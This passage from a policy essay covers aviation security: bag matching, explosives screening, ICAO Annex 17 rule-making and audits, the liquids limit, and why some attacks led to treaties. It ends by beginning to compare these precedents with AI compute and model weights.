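Matching works only if the bomber is unwilling to die with the other passengers, as the National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) points out. On 11 September 2001 an American computer system selected several of the hijackers for extra precautions. For most of them, the only consequence was that the airline did not load their checked bags until they had boarded.

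A passenger may also carry a bomb without knowing it. In April 1986 security staff at Heathrow stopped a woman who was about to board an El Al flight with a suitcase her fiancé had asked her to take. It contained a bomb. Matching would have cleared the suitcase, but staff found the bomb by questioning passengers and searching their bags.

An airline that accepts transferred bags depends on other airlines' checks. Air India's programme required staff to unload the bags of passengers who failed to board, but this did not stop a suitcase that Canadian Pacific had forwarded, whose owner had stayed in Vancouver.

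### The American trial of 1997

Many American airlines opposed matching on domestic flights, where aircraft spend little time at the gate and many passengers change planes. Their trade association objected that the new measures would radically change the business, according to FlightGlobal. In *Airline Insecurity* (2002), Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, recalled that the FAA had resisted her office's calls for matching, arguing that there had never been a major domestic attack.

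In May 1997 researchers tested bag matching by applying it to every checked bag on about 4 per cent of US domestic routes for two weeks. The trial covered eleven airlines, about 8,000 flights and 750,000 passengers. *Safe At Home?* (Barnett, Shumsky and colleagues, 2001) reports that matching delayed about one flight in seven, by seven minutes on average, which works out to one minute per flight across all flights. INFORMS's *Little Disruption to US Aviation if International Anti-Terrorist Measure Is Adopted* (2001) puts the cost at about 40 cents per passenger. The researchers also expected airlines to lose fewer bags.

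By 2001 airlines were matching the bags of the 5 per cent of passengers selected by computer. The study estimated that this cost 20 cents per passenger and delayed flights by an average of 15 seconds. Matching everyone would therefore add only another 20 cents per passenger and 45 seconds to the average delay. The extra cost is less certain than the total because the trial tested full matching. Barnett (1997), in *Positive Passenger Baggage Match*, explained that any figure for 5 per cent had to be scaled down from such data.

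The trial showed that the airlines had exaggerated the disruption matching would cause. It could not show how many bombings matching would prevent, and Barnett said nobody knew. He compared matching to the protective seals that manufacturers put on food and medicine after the Tylenol poisonings. Those seals cost billions of dollars, although nobody can count the poisonings they have prevented.

### How machines look for explosives

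An ordinary X-ray machine sends a beam through the bag and measures how much comes out. The fraction that gets through a uniform object is e^(−μx), where *x* is the object's thickness and μ depends on the material and the energy of the beam. A single image shows only the product μx. Ten centimetres of a material with a μ of 0.2 per centimetre and five centimetres of one with a μ of 0.4 both let through e^(−2), or about 14 per cent of the beam.

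Many machines measure the X-ray beam at two energies. Light elements such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen absorb the two energies differently from metals, so software can show organic material in one colour and metal in another. This narrows the search, but most explosives are organic, and so are food, books and shoes.

A computed tomography (CT) machine, like a hospital scanner, takes X-ray measurements from many angles. A computer combines them into cross-sections and calculates μ, a measure of how strongly the material at each point weakens the X-rays. This separates the effect of the material from the effect of its thickness. The software then estimates each object's density and mass, and raises an alarm if they fall within the ranges for known explosives. Some harmless objects fall within the same ranges, and narrowing the ranges to reduce false alarms would mean missing more bombs.

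After Lockerbie, the FAA turned to a different device, which bombards a bag with neutrons and detects the gamma rays that nitrogen then gives off. It planned to make airlines buy 150 of these machines for $175 million, or about $1.2 million each. The President's Commission advised the FAA to wait. In normal airport use, the machine could reliably detect only charges at least twice the size of the Lockerbie bomb.

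### Why nearly every alarm is false

In a hypothetical example, airports screen 100 million bags, one of which contains a bomb. The screening machines raise an alarm for 99 per cent of bombs and 1 per cent of harmless bags.

- **Real alarms:** 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so the machine will almost certainly catch the bomb.
- **False alarms:** 99,999,999 × 0.01, or about 1,000,000.
- **Chance that a given alarm is real:** 0.99 ÷ 1,000,000.99, or about one in a million.

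A machine that flags a million bags out of 100 million is very useful, because staff can concentrate on the bags it flags. But they will spend whole careers clearing harmless suitcases, and it is hard to stay alert when every previous alarm has been false. A machine with a tenth as many false alarms would still produce 100,000.

Screeners usually reduce false alarms by checking bags in stages. If an operator looking at the images clears 95 per cent of a million false alarms, 50,000 remain. If a slower and more precise machine clears 99 per cent of those, staff have to open only 500 bags. Each stage could also clear a real bomb. The stages help most when they rely on different evidence, because a suitcase that confuses one scanner may well confuse another of the same type.

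Matching has the same problem. Nearly every bag without a passenger belongs to someone like the man who missed flight 103.

### From selected bags to all of them

British airports built staged screening systems into their baggage conveyors during the 1990s, and by the end of the decade they were screening all checked bags on international flights. Other European governments agreed to do the same by the end of 2002. In much of Europe the airport was responsible for screening, so it could install one system for all airlines to share and recover the cost through its charges.

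In the United States, airlines paid for screening checked baggage, so each had a reason to keep costs down. The FAA could not easily order them to buy equipment that did not yet work well. In 1990 Congress barred the agency from requiring explosives detectors until it had certified that they could find the amounts of explosive bombers were likely to use. The first CT machine was certified in 1994. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1996) told Congress that conventional X-ray equipment still had limited ability to find explosives in checked bags.

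The next push for screening came after an accident, the explosion of TWA flight 800 near New York in July 1996. Many people assumed that a bomb was responsible, and President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore. By the time investigators blamed a fuel tank, the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) had called for more federal money for security, and the government had begun buying CT machines for airports, though these checked only a small share of domestic bags.

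In May 2001 Barnett thought that machines to screen all checked luggage in the United States were "many years and perhaps decades away". That November, after the September 11 attacks, Congress ordered airports to have them by the end of 2002, although the hijackers had not put bombs in the hold. A new federal agency took over screening from the airlines, and a ticket fee helped to pay for it. Most airports met the deadline, although many relied on devices that test swabs taken from bags, and Congress gave some airports another year. Suitable machines had existed since 1994, so by 2001 the main obstacle was that nobody had been willing to order and pay for enough of them.

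Whether full screening was worth the money is less clear. Critics objected to spending up to $12 billion on luggage when the new agency's annual budget for all threats to all forms of transport was about $8 billion. *Safer Skies* (2008) describes research finding that each extra dollar bought much less security when airports screened everyone's bags than when they screened only those of selected passengers. Later work by Jacobson and others also counted deterrence and found that the answer depended on how much full screening discouraged attacks, which is very hard to measure. Screening only selected passengers' bags also relies on the selection process to identify the bomber.

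Canada, the first country to require matching, planned to screen all checked bags from 1 January 2006, more than twenty years after Air India 182. Major still wanted airlines to carry unaccompanied bags only after searching and sealing them and holding them for at least 24 hours. Passengers in British Columbia have since reported that their bags flew without them, according to the Prince George Citizen's *Unaccompanied bags still on aircraft 38 years after Air India bombings*. Three of Canada's four major airlines would not tell the newspaper whether they remove such bags.

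## ICAO security standards, their audits and the limits on liquids

Canada and the United States ordered airlines to match or screen checked bags under their own laws, but a bomb can enter the air transport system at any airport. ICAO sets common security rules for all its members in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention. The annex grew out of the extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly in June 1970. States received draft standards for comment in December 1972, and the Council adopted the annex on 22 March 1974, according to ICAO's *Annex 17- Security*.

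ICAO's *Annex 17* (2022) contains Standards, which bind states unless they notify a difference, and Recommended Practices, which states need only "endeavour" to follow. For example, it requires states to share information about threats as far as practicable, but only recommends that they share the results of their security audits on request.

### How a rule changes without a new treaty

Unlike a new treaty, a change to Annex 17 needs no ratification, because states accepted the amendment procedure when they joined the Chicago Convention.

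1. **Proposal.** The Aviation Security Panel, whose members governments nominate, drafts a change.
2. **Comments.** ICAO sends the draft to every member state for comment.
3. **Vote.** Two-thirds of the Council must approve it. That meant 24 of 36 members until November 2026, when the Council grew to 40, as reported by Gibertini (2026), in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*. It now means 27.
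4. **Disapproval.** ICAO sends the adopted text to all 193 members. It takes effect on a date the Council has set, unless a majority of them (at least 97) register their disapproval first.
5. **Application.** States must comply from a later date. A state that will not change its own rules must notify ICAO of the difference within 60 days of the vote.

The Council adopted the eighteenth amendment on 28 February 2022. It took effect on 18 July and applied from 18 November. All the earlier amendments also took effect. By comparison, five objections are enough to stop a change to the technical annex of the 1991 explosives treaty.

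The procedure can be even faster after an attack. On 7 December 2001, less than three months after the September 11 attacks, the Council adopted rules on protecting the cockpit and extended Annex 17 to domestic flights as far as practicable. The Beijing treaties, a response to the same attacks, did not enter into force until 2018.

This speed has a drawback, because a state that cannot block a Standard can still exempt itself by notifying a difference, which nobody has to approve. Other governments have some leverage, since they can ask that state for extra security on particular flights, and Annex 17 requires it to agree as far as practicable.

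The nineteenth amendment shows how states use the process to protect their own arrangements. ICAO sent out the draft on 12 December 2025, and the Council was due to consider it in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the draft defines transfer and transit passengers, asks states to consider human factors in all security procedures, and changes the Standard on searching aircraft before departure.

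The EU cared most about that last change. Under "one-stop security", an airport does not repeat checks that another airport has already done to an equivalent standard. Annex 17 allowed this for transfer passengers and their bags, but not for searches of the aircraft itself, so European states that skipped those searches risked criticism from ICAO's auditors. The Commission wanted to bring the Standard into line with European practice, which is reasonable if the first airport's checks are as good as the Commission assumes. European officials had met in February to agree a joint response to the draft, according to ECAC's *European Coordination Group discusses positions ahead of key ICAO security meetings* (2026), and few other regions can coordinate so many votes.

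### Thirty years of rules on checked bags

The rules on checked bags show how slowly a recommendation can become an obligation, even though each amendment takes only months.

| Adopted by the Council | Applied from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 1985 | 19 December 1987 | Standard on matching bags to passengers |
| 11 September 1992 | 1 April 1993 | New provisions on comprehensive screening of checked bags |
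| 7 December 2001 | 1 January 2006 | Standard requiring screening of all checked bags on international flights |
| 28 February 2022 | 18 November 2022 | Standard requiring screening methods that can detect explosives |

The 1985 amendment came six months after the bombing of Air India 182. The Council treated it as urgent, and most of it applied after five months. But the Council gave states two years to comply with one Standard and asked those that could comply sooner to do so. The date for that Standard matches the start of the international rule on bag matching.

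ICAO recommended screening every bag for more than a decade before making it compulsory in 2006. British airports had already been doing it for several years. The 2006 rule still left the method largely to each state. ICAO describes its 2022 Standard as a way to make states use methods "capable of detecting explosives and explosive devices". The United States had certified the first CT machine for that purpose in 1994.

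The delay probably arose because a worldwide Standard has to allow for states with little money. If the Council had required such machines in 1994, most members could not have bought them, and many would have notified a difference or ignored the rule. Annex 17 therefore tends to spread measures that richer states have already adopted.

### What ICAO's auditors examine

For its first quarter century, Annex 17 had no regular inspection system. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, ICAO launched the Universal Security Audit Programme, whose audits are mandatory for member states.

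An audit mainly examines how well a government supervises security. It covers eight "critical elements", which include legislation, staff training, the approval of airlines' and airports' security programmes, and the government's own inspections. Auditors ask a list of questions on each element. If 40 questions on training apply to a country and it answers 30 satisfactorily, it scores 75 per cent for training. Its overall score is the average of its scores for the eight elements (Ibiyemi, 2024, *Nigeria's performance in latest ICAO USAP-CMA audit declines to 71.04%*). A separate indicator measures compliance with the Standards in Annex 17.

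ICAO's auditors visit sites outside the ministry. In Thailand, they spent two weeks in November 2025 at the aviation authority, the immigration and customs services, two airports and an air traffic control centre, according to Nation Thailand's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand's aviation security standards* (2025).

ICAO had completed two rounds of audits by 2013. ICAO's *USAP CMA Activities* says the second round showed that a "one size fits all" approach was not always the best way to assess a state. Since 2015 its audit programme has used "continuous monitoring", in which ICAO chooses the type and timing of each audit partly according to risk. Some audits are full visits, some cover only a few subjects, and some rely on documents alone.

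ICAO audits states' aviation security less often than the name of its programme, the Universal Security Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach, suggests. From 2022 to 2024 the programme carried out 84 audits, 13 of them based only on documents, according to ICAO (2025). At that rate, each of the 193 members would be audited about once every seven years. States asked to postpone roughly 30 per cent of audits, often so late that ICAO could not arrange to visit another country instead.

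### What the scores show

At the end of 2024, the average score for government oversight was 72.01 per cent, and average compliance with Annex 17 was 70.65 per cent. Of the 188 states that ICAO had audited, 87 scored above 75 per cent for oversight. ICAO wants 65 per cent of states to reach that level by 2027 and 80 per cent by 2030, so another 35 to 40 states must reach it to meet the first target.

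The lowest average, 55.6 per cent, was for quality control, meaning a government's own checks on whether airports and airlines follow the rules. Other weaknesses were closer to the checkpoint:

- 48 per cent of audited states had not made sure that everyone who screens passengers or bags was certified;
- 61 per cent were unable to set minimum detection settings for screening equipment;
- 43 per cent had not ensured that airports had detailed enough procedures for screening passengers and their bags;
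- 39 per cent lacked enough qualified inspectors with the legal power to enforce the rules.

ICAO calls the most serious failings, which pose an immediate risk to international flights, "significant security concerns". It first tells the state, which may be able to fix the problem before other governments hear of it. States dealt with 17 preliminary concerns this way between 2022 and 2024. If a state does not fix the problem, ICAO posts the concern on a secure website for member states, and a team may later visit to confirm the fix. Twenty-four concerns in 11 states remained open at the end of 2024.

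ICAO does not publicly name those 11 states, although the same report names six countries with unresolved concerns about flight safety, including Russia, Ecuador and Bhutan. The difference is defensible because a public list of airports with weak security would help an attacker choose a target, while a list of countries with poor safety oversight would not. But secrecy also prevents passengers, journalists and insurers from pressing a state to improve, so only other governments can do so.

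States may publish their own results, and they have an incentive to do so when the results are good. Uganda announced a score of 81.6 per cent, compared with a regional average of 64.5 per cent, according to *Uganda Aviation Scores Above Regional and Global Averages* (Tuhaise, 2025).

### Do the audits test paperwork or performance?

Critics complain that a state can score well by writing the right laws and manuals. ICAO's members evidently shared some of this concern, because in 2016 the Assembly asked for a review of the programme so that it would provide reliable information about security measures "on the ground". ICAO has since carried out 26 recommendations from a study group and changed how it calculates compliance with Annex 17.

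Nigeria's results give the critics some support. Ibiyemi reports that its score fell from 96.3 per cent in 2015 to 71.04 per cent in the latest audit. Either its oversight had become much worse in nine years, the later audit was stricter, or the first score was too generous. Outsiders cannot tell which, but if either of the last two explanations is right, the near-perfect 2015 score was weak evidence about the country's airports.

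However, auditors do observe airports at work, and they reported frequent failures in the screening of passengers and bags. Paperwork also matters more than the criticism implies. A screener cannot reliably find a bomb if nobody has set the machine correctly, and a government without inspectors will not discover the mistake. Pan Am's handling of transferred bags in 1988 illustrates both points. The FAA had a clear written rule, and its inspectors visited the airports three times without citing the airline for breaking it.

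The scores are therefore a fair guide to whether a government could notice and correct bad screening, but a poor one to how often a bomb would get through. Measuring that would require covert tests with dummy devices. Annex 17 provides for tests that simulate an attack, but ICAO's published averages contain no detection rates. The formula also counts satisfactory answers without giving extra weight to the failures an attacker could most easily exploit.

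### The 2006 plot and the limit on liquids

In August 2006, governments took only hours to change what passengers could carry, and did not wait for ICAO. British police arrested a group of suspects on the night of 9 August, and by the next morning Britain had banned almost all hand luggage on departing flights. Passengers could take only a few essentials, such as travel documents and necessary medicines, in a clear plastic bag. The United States banned liquids and gels from the cabin the same day.

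The courts took much longer to establish what the men had planned. In September 2008 a jury convicted three of them, Abdulla Ahmed Ali, Assad Sarwar and Tanvir Hussain, of conspiracy to murder, but could not agree whether they had meant to attack aircraft. A second jury decided in September 2009 that they had conspired to blow up airliners with homemade liquid bombs, and the judge gave them life sentences with minimum terms of 32 to 40 years. By then, passengers had been following the rules on liquids for three years. Governments had acted on intelligence, which was probably unavoidable because waiting for proof could have led to the loss of several airliners.

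The total bans were too disruptive to last. The United States began allowing small containers again in late September 2006. From 6 November the EU, including Britain, allowed containers of up to 100 millilitres if they all fitted into one clear, resealable one-litre bag. The American limit of 3.4 fluid ounces is practically the same.

ICAO recommended similar limits to all its members in a confidential letter dated 1 December, sixteen weeks after the arrests. The guidelines let passengers carry larger bottles from airport shops in sealed, tamper-evident bags. Scoop's *UN Issues Guidelines to Thwart Terrorists from Blowing Up Planes*, a UN press release, gives 1 March 2007 as the deadline for applying them, while a later ICAO paper gives 31 March.

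The limit was neither a treaty nor a Standard, so it needed no Council vote under the annex procedure and no disapproval period. States had practical reasons to adopt it anyway. Staff could enforce it by checking the size of containers, without new machines. Britain, the rest of the EU and the United States had already imposed it, so passengers from a country that ignored it would have had their oversized bottles confiscated when they changed planes in London or New York.

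The same simplicity helps explain why the limit has lasted. ICAO still says that all states should keep it until "effective, efficient and widely adoptable" detection technology is available. The EU planned to drop it by April 2013 but postponed the change because airports were not ready. In *'Temporary' security restriction remains in force at Jersey Airport*, Innes (2026) found the limit still in place at the airport twenty years after it was introduced, with no specific plans to end it.

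### New scanners and an uneven end to the limit

Airports are replacing the X-ray machines for hand luggage with CT scanners, which they already used for checked bags. With the new scanners, passengers can usually leave liquids and laptops in their bags. Regulators allow large bottles only if they trust the scanner's software to recognise dangerous liquids in them.

In 2024 regulators judged the new scanners inadequate for large bottles of liquid, which some passengers had already been carrying past them. Britain had told its main airports to install the scanners by June, and a few had already stopped applying the 100 ml limit. A week after the deadline, the government ordered those airports to restore the limit and apply individually for permission to lift it, Simon Calder reports in The Independent. The EU restored its limit at airports with the new scanners that September. ICAO's *Developments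 in LAGs Screening Technology and Policy* (2025), a paper by the British and American members of its security panel, explains that the software had not performed as expected in tests with larger volumes.

Airports had paid for the equipment but could not use its main advantage. Their trade association, ACI (2025), complained that slow certification was delaying any return on the investment and that differences between countries' rules were raising costs. Both complaints are fair, though the failed tests are also a reason to certify carefully.

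UK regulators have since approved the larger limit airport by airport. Heathrow finished a £1 billion upgrade on 23 January 2026 and now allows containers of up to two litres. Edinburgh and Birmingham do too, according to Baker's *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*. Passengers at all UK airports can leave liquids in their bags, but some airports still limit containers to 100 ml.

In July 2025 the European Commission confirmed that it had approved scanners for containers of up to two litres (Carter, *Airports in EU can now ditch 100ml liquids rule for hand luggage*). Airports could then drop the 100 ml limit but did not have to, and Euronews (2026) reported in January that most had not. Shannon in Ireland lifted the limit on 7 September 2026, after upgrading scanners it had installed in 2021 (Corry, 2026, *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres*). Munich was about to end it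 at every checkpoint that month (ntv, 2026, *An diesem Flughafen fällt die 100-Milliliter-Regel fürs Handgepäck ganz weg*).

Every checkpoint in the United States still applied the limit on liquids in 2026, according to the travel website Deep Arrival. A passenger can therefore take a two-litre bottle through security at Heathrow but not in New York on the way home.

The British and American paper predicted such differences, because some countries would get the new scanners years after others, "if at all". It also noted that ICAO's experts still rated the remaining risk from bombs carried by people, including liquid bombs, as medium to high. ICAO still advises every state to keep the limit until suitable technology can be widely adopted. But the limit was never a Standard, so Britain and the EU did not have to notify ICAO of a difference when they began to lift it.

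## Why some attacks produced binding rules quickly and others did not

Governments banned liquids from aircraft cabins within hours of the arrests in August 2006, but the treaties that followed the September 11 attacks took more than sixteen years to enter into force. Most other responses fell in between. The table gives the delays to the nearest month.

| Attack | Response | Attack to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
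|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFLP hijacking of an El Al airliner, July 1968 | Hague Convention | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| Swissair bombing, February 1970 | Montreal Convention | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| Southern Airways hijacking, November 1972 | US–Cuba agreement | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Air India bombing, June 1985 | ICAO Standard on bag matching | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Rome and Vienna airport attacks, December 1985 | Airports protocol of 1988 | 26 | 17 | 43 |
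| Lockerbie bombing, December 1988 | Convention on marking plastic explosives | 26 | 88 | 114 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Beijing Protocol | 108 | 88 | 196 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Beijing Convention | 108 | 94 | 202 |
| Plot to bomb airliners with liquids, August 2006 | ICAO guidelines on liquids (not binding) | 4 | 3 or 4 | 7 or 8 |
| Gunpowder bombings, no single attack | No treaty | – | – | – |
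| Oklahoma City fertiliser bomb, April 1995 | No treaty | – | – | – |

How quickly a rule followed an attack depends partly on which date one counts from. The Hague Convention came 29 months after the El Al hijacking but only three months after the PFLP hijackings of September 1970. By then ICAO's lawyers had finished their draft and the conference was three months away, so the September hijackings may have won the treaty some votes but did not prompt it. The US–Cuba agreement can be counted as taking three months, but Cuba had first proposed returning hijackers in 1961.

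States adopted the 1991 convention on marking explosives 26 months after Lockerbie, and the airports protocol 26 months after the attacks that prompted it. The protocol entered into force 17 months after adoption, but the marking convention took 88 months, until nine and a half years after Lockerbie. One reason is that the protocol needed ten ratifications and the marking convention needed 35. The Hague Convention had only fifteen parties late in 1971, so a threshold of 35 would have delayed it too. But the Beijing treaties needed only 22 ratifications and took just as long as the marking convention to enter into force.

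The Tokyo Convention did not follow a wave of hijackings, and it took 75 months to enter into force. The Hague Convention took ten months, though it needed only two fewer ratifications. The last five of the twelve ratifications the Tokyo Convention needed came within about a year, as hijackings multiplied. This is some evidence that attacks speed up ratification as well as negotiation.

### How rival blocs agreed on hijacking

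Hijackers crossed the Iron Curtain in both directions. From 1947, people fleeing the new communist governments of Eastern Europe diverted aircraft to Austria, West Germany and Italy, and Western governments gave them asylum. When Czechoslovakia asked for one hijacker's return, American officials replied that there was no legal basis to extradite him.

By the late 1960s most hijackings went from capitalist to socialist countries, especially from the United States to Cuba. Moscow took "a rather tolerant approach" to them, the historian Erik Scott says in *First Soviet hijacking triggers insights into Cold War boundaries* (University of Kansas, 2019). Soviet officials saw these hijackings as a symptom of discontent under capitalism. The Soviet Union stayed out of the Tokyo Convention and ICAO's early work on hijacking because it wanted to decide for itself what counted as air piracy, the political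 scientist Gilbert writes in *Article Review 121* (2019), a review of Scott's research.

On 15 October 1970 Pranas Brazinskas and his 15-year-old son Algirdas hijacked an Aeroflot flight to Turkey, during which a stewardess died. It was reportedly the fourth attempt on a Soviet airliner and the first to succeed, according to JTA's *Soviet plane hijacked to Turkey no confirmation hijackers were Jewish*. Twelve days later, according to the Aviation Safety Network, two passengers hijacked a small Aeroflot aircraft to Sinop, also in Turkey. In his survey for Nixon late that year, Irwin mentioned the "hard and loud demands" of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia that hijackers be extradited, but he doubted that either country would cut flights to Cuba over the issue.

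The Soviet Union must have decided to join the Chicago Convention, and so ICAO, before the Aeroflot hijacking of 15 October 1970, perhaps because of the earlier failed attempts. United Nations records show that it lodged its document joining the Convention on the day of the hijacking. Its membership took effect on 14 November, just over two weeks before the Hague conference opened. The hijacking better explains why the Soviet Union and its allies then pressed so hard for compulsory extradition.

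The treaty's duty to prosecute or extradite offered each bloc something. The Soviet Union could expect that a hijacker who reached the West would at least face a prosecutor, and Western governments could still refuse to send him back. Zoller (2018) explains in *Criminalizing Insurgents*, a history of Western responses to terrorism, that Arab and African delegates had accepted the same compromise in 1969 because it did not force them to extradite anyone. The Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria were among the treaty's first fifteen parties, along with the United States, Israel and Jordan.

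The vote at The Hague was 74 to none, according to the law journal article *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1971). Algeria abstained mainly because the treaty ignored hijackers' motives. Chile abstained because its government had just changed and its delegates had not had time to get instructions.

The treaty did not bring back the two men who had hijacked the Aeroflot flight. They spent most of the 1970s in Turkey and then travelled through Italy and Venezuela to the United States, where they stayed. A Soviet court tried them in their absence in 1974.

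### Why the maker of Semtex supported marking

Czechoslovakia's role in the 1989 initiative is more surprising, because it made and exported the explosive that investigators blamed for Lockerbie. The end of communist rule cannot explain this. Tswanya records that Britain and Czechoslovakia submitted their draft resolution to the ICAO Assembly of September and October 1989, and the protests that brought down the communist government began only in mid-November.

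Czechoslovakia's most likely motive was to protect its reputation and its sales. Opposing a marker after Lockerbie would have made it look like a supplier defending terrorists' access to its product. But if it had marked Semtex on its own, customers who wanted unmarked explosive could have gone to a competitor. A treaty would require competitors in the countries that joined to add a marker too.

This explanation is an inference, though the country's later conduct fits it. Its factory made marked Semtex from 1991, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia were among the first producers to join the treaty. The new government had a further reason to continue, because President Václav Havel had said in March 1990 that its predecessor sold Libya 1,000 tons of Semtex.

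### Testing the explanations

At least seven conditions might explain why some attacks led to binding rules: shared exposure, a narrow subject, an existing forum, few producers, low cost, pressure from the industry, and powerful victims. About ten cases are too few to show which mattered most. The cases are also not independent, because ICAO negotiated most of the agreements and its lawyers reused earlier texts. Hindsight biases the choice of cases too, because it is easier to find the attack behind a treaty than to list all the attacks that led to nothing. A counterexample can still show that a condition is not enough by itself or is not necessary.

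Shared exposure fits the Hague Convention well, but the US–Cuba agreement shows that timing also matters. By 1970 Cuba counted 33 aircraft and 264 vessels taken from it to the United States and other countries, according to *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*. The United States refused to return hijackers in 1961, when most of the losses were Cuban, and Cuba refused in 1968, when most were American. Although both countries had suffered losses, they reached an agreement only after the Southern Airways case, when both governments wanted to end hijacking at the same time. Shared exposure also does not guarantee a treaty, since fertiliser bombs have struck Britain, the United States and many other countries, which still have no common rules on fertiliser.

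A narrow subject helped delegates avoid arguing about which political violence was legitimate, because ICAO's lawyers only had to agree that seizing an aircraft was a crime. The UN could not avoid that argument in the 1970s. Blumenau's *The Other Battleground of the Cold War* (2014) describes how the West's disputes with the Soviet bloc and with the Third World paralysed the UN's work on terrorism.

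Governments in the Americas faced a similar choice in 1970, after insurgents had kidnapped several diplomats. Argentina's foreign minister wanted a broad convention on terrorism that would brand all the region's insurgents as criminals. Mark Feldman, the State Department lawyer who also worked on the Cuban talks, wanted to cover only attacks on diplomats, partly because this would be easier to achieve (Zoller describes the dispute). The same narrow approach worked for explosives. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly, which had never agreed on a definition of terrorism, urged ICAO to intensify its work on marking explosives.

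Zoller argues that treating attackers as ordinary criminals was a political choice, because it denied national liberation movements the status of combatants. Algeria's reason for abstaining at The Hague suggests that some governments saw this at the time. A narrow subject does not always lead to agreement either, as with taggants for gunpowder, which were a narrower and more technical matter than hijacking. The Beijing treaties also avoid defining terrorism, but they took nine years to negotiate.

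ICAO saved negotiators time because it already had a legal committee and a procedure for turning drafts into treaties. Bomb ingredients had no comparable forum. But having a forum also made delegates cautious. According to Zoller, they refused to consider sanctions in 1969 because ICAO membership was voluntary and they feared wrecking the organisation. ICAO later hosted the failed sanctions talks of 1973 and the slow negotiations that led to Beijing. The United States and Cuba reached the fastest agreement in the table without a forum, negotiating through other countries' embassies.

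Plastic explosive, unlike fertiliser, has few producers and a marker that costs little compared with the product. Gunpowder makes both differences less convincing as explanations for how quickly binding rules followed. Taggants in gunpowder would have cost no more, relative to the product's price, than the marker in C-4, although tracing buyers would also have required new sales records. The bigger difference was that millions of sport shooters used gunpowder.

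A small industry can also resist regulation more easily. Only four manufacturers took part in the American tagging trial, and they ended it by withdrawing. In 1989, by contrast, a leading producer of plastic explosive supported regulation. After September 11, Congress ordered machines to screen every checked bag despite a cost of up to $12 billion.

Pilots, airlines and insurers pressed governments hard over hijacking. *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* credits them with turning world opinion against hijackers. Insurers had a lot of money at stake. After the PFLP blew up a Pan Am jumbo jet in Cairo in 1970, the airline sued for $24 million because its insurers could not agree whether the war-risk policy or the general policy should pay.

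Workers had more leverage, because they could refuse to serve a country. In early 1969 American transport unions called for a UN agreement on extraditing hijackers and an end to air services to countries that sheltered them. Irwin told Nixon that international associations of pilots, travel agents and transport workers had often been ready to boycott such countries. They had generally held back to let governments act first, but he thought they might well go ahead if the United States signaled approval.

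These groups had less influence over what the treaties contained. They did not get a treaty on sanctions. Tswanya writes that the pilots' federation tried "in vain" to extend the 1988 airports protocol to town terminals and to coaches carrying passengers and crew. The airlines' association failed to extend the 1991 convention to all industrially made explosives. Airlines also resisted measures that would inconvenience their customers. Gilbert blames this resistance for prolonging the era of hijacking, which is plausible for the United States, where hijackings fell sharply once the government made airlines search everyone.

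At the 1991 conference, Cuba and India complained that their losses had brought no such response, which suggests that the victims' nationality mattered. The Cubana bombing killed 73 people and the Air India bombing killed 329, but neither led to a treaty. The Lockerbie bombing killed 270 people, most of them American, and led to one. Britain and the United States also had permanent seats on the Security Council, which called within six months of the attack for faster work on marking explosives, while Cuba had no such influence in 1976.

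The complaints are only partly fair. Researchers did not yet have a workable marker when the Cubana aircraft exploded. ICAO did respond to the Air India bombing with its Standard on bag matching, which it adopted faster than any of its treaties, but the Standard did not prevent the bombing of Pan Am 103.

Attacks on the citizens of powerful states did not always lead to a treaty. In April 1986 a bomb killed four Americans on a TWA airliner approaching Athens. Tswanya calls it the first attack on civil aviation in which the available evidence proved the use of plastic explosive, yet no treaty on marking plastic explosives followed until after Lockerbie. The United States also failed to get compulsory extradition or sanctions into the Hague Convention. Influence seems to have helped states more in getting a subject onto the agenda than in deciding what the treaty would contain.

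In most of the quicker cases, the governments whose agreement was essential wanted a rule at the same time, and the rule did not make them give up a power they valued. They could still refuse to extradite a hijacker, and they could keep unmarked explosives in their shells and mines. This pattern could fit almost any successful treaty in hindsight, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next one.

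### The ratifications that followed Resolution 1373

The Beijing treaties progressed slowly, but the Security Council imposed binding rules seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. Resolution 1373, adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, obliged every UN member to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. No parliament had to ratify it first. The Council did not define terrorism, so governments could apply their own definitions. Onuma and Salazar recall that the countries that met at ICAO after the attacks only pledged to cooperate.

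Resolution 1373 also called on states to join the existing terrorism treaties, including those on aviation, "as soon as possible". This wording created no legal duty. But the Council asked every government to report to a new committee within 90 days on how it was carrying out the resolution, so a state that had not joined the treaties could expect questions.

Many states ratified terrorism treaties after the September 11 attacks. Before then, only Britain and Botswana had joined all twelve of the main ones. The clearest example is the 1999 UN treaty on terrorist financing, which needed 22 parties to enter into force and had four in early September 2001. It entered into force in April 2002 and had more than 100 parties within three years of the attacks. Most states already belonged to the Hague and Montreal Conventions, so fewer were left to join, but some did. Cuba became a party to the Hague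 Convention in late 2001, after more than thirty years outside it, and Andorra followed in October 2004.

Nobody can separate the resolution's effect from the effects of the attacks themselves and of American pressure. Many states joined the marking convention in these years, but joining was easier than complying, and it is still unclear how well they carry it out.

The Beijing treaties came too late to benefit from the wave of action that followed the September 11 attacks. They opened for signature in September 2010, nine years after the attacks, when most of the conduct they covered was already a crime under older treaties.

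## How far these precedents fit computing power and AI model weights

The same question now arises for two inputs to artificial intelligence (AI), compute and model weights. Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips supply. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that training produces. Both are widely used for lawful purposes, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that more capable models could also help people carry out biological and cyber attacks.

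| | Plastic explosive | Ammonium nitrate fertiliser | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 25 treaty parties say they make it | Many factories and far more sellers | One to three companies at many steps of production | A few companies train the most capable models |
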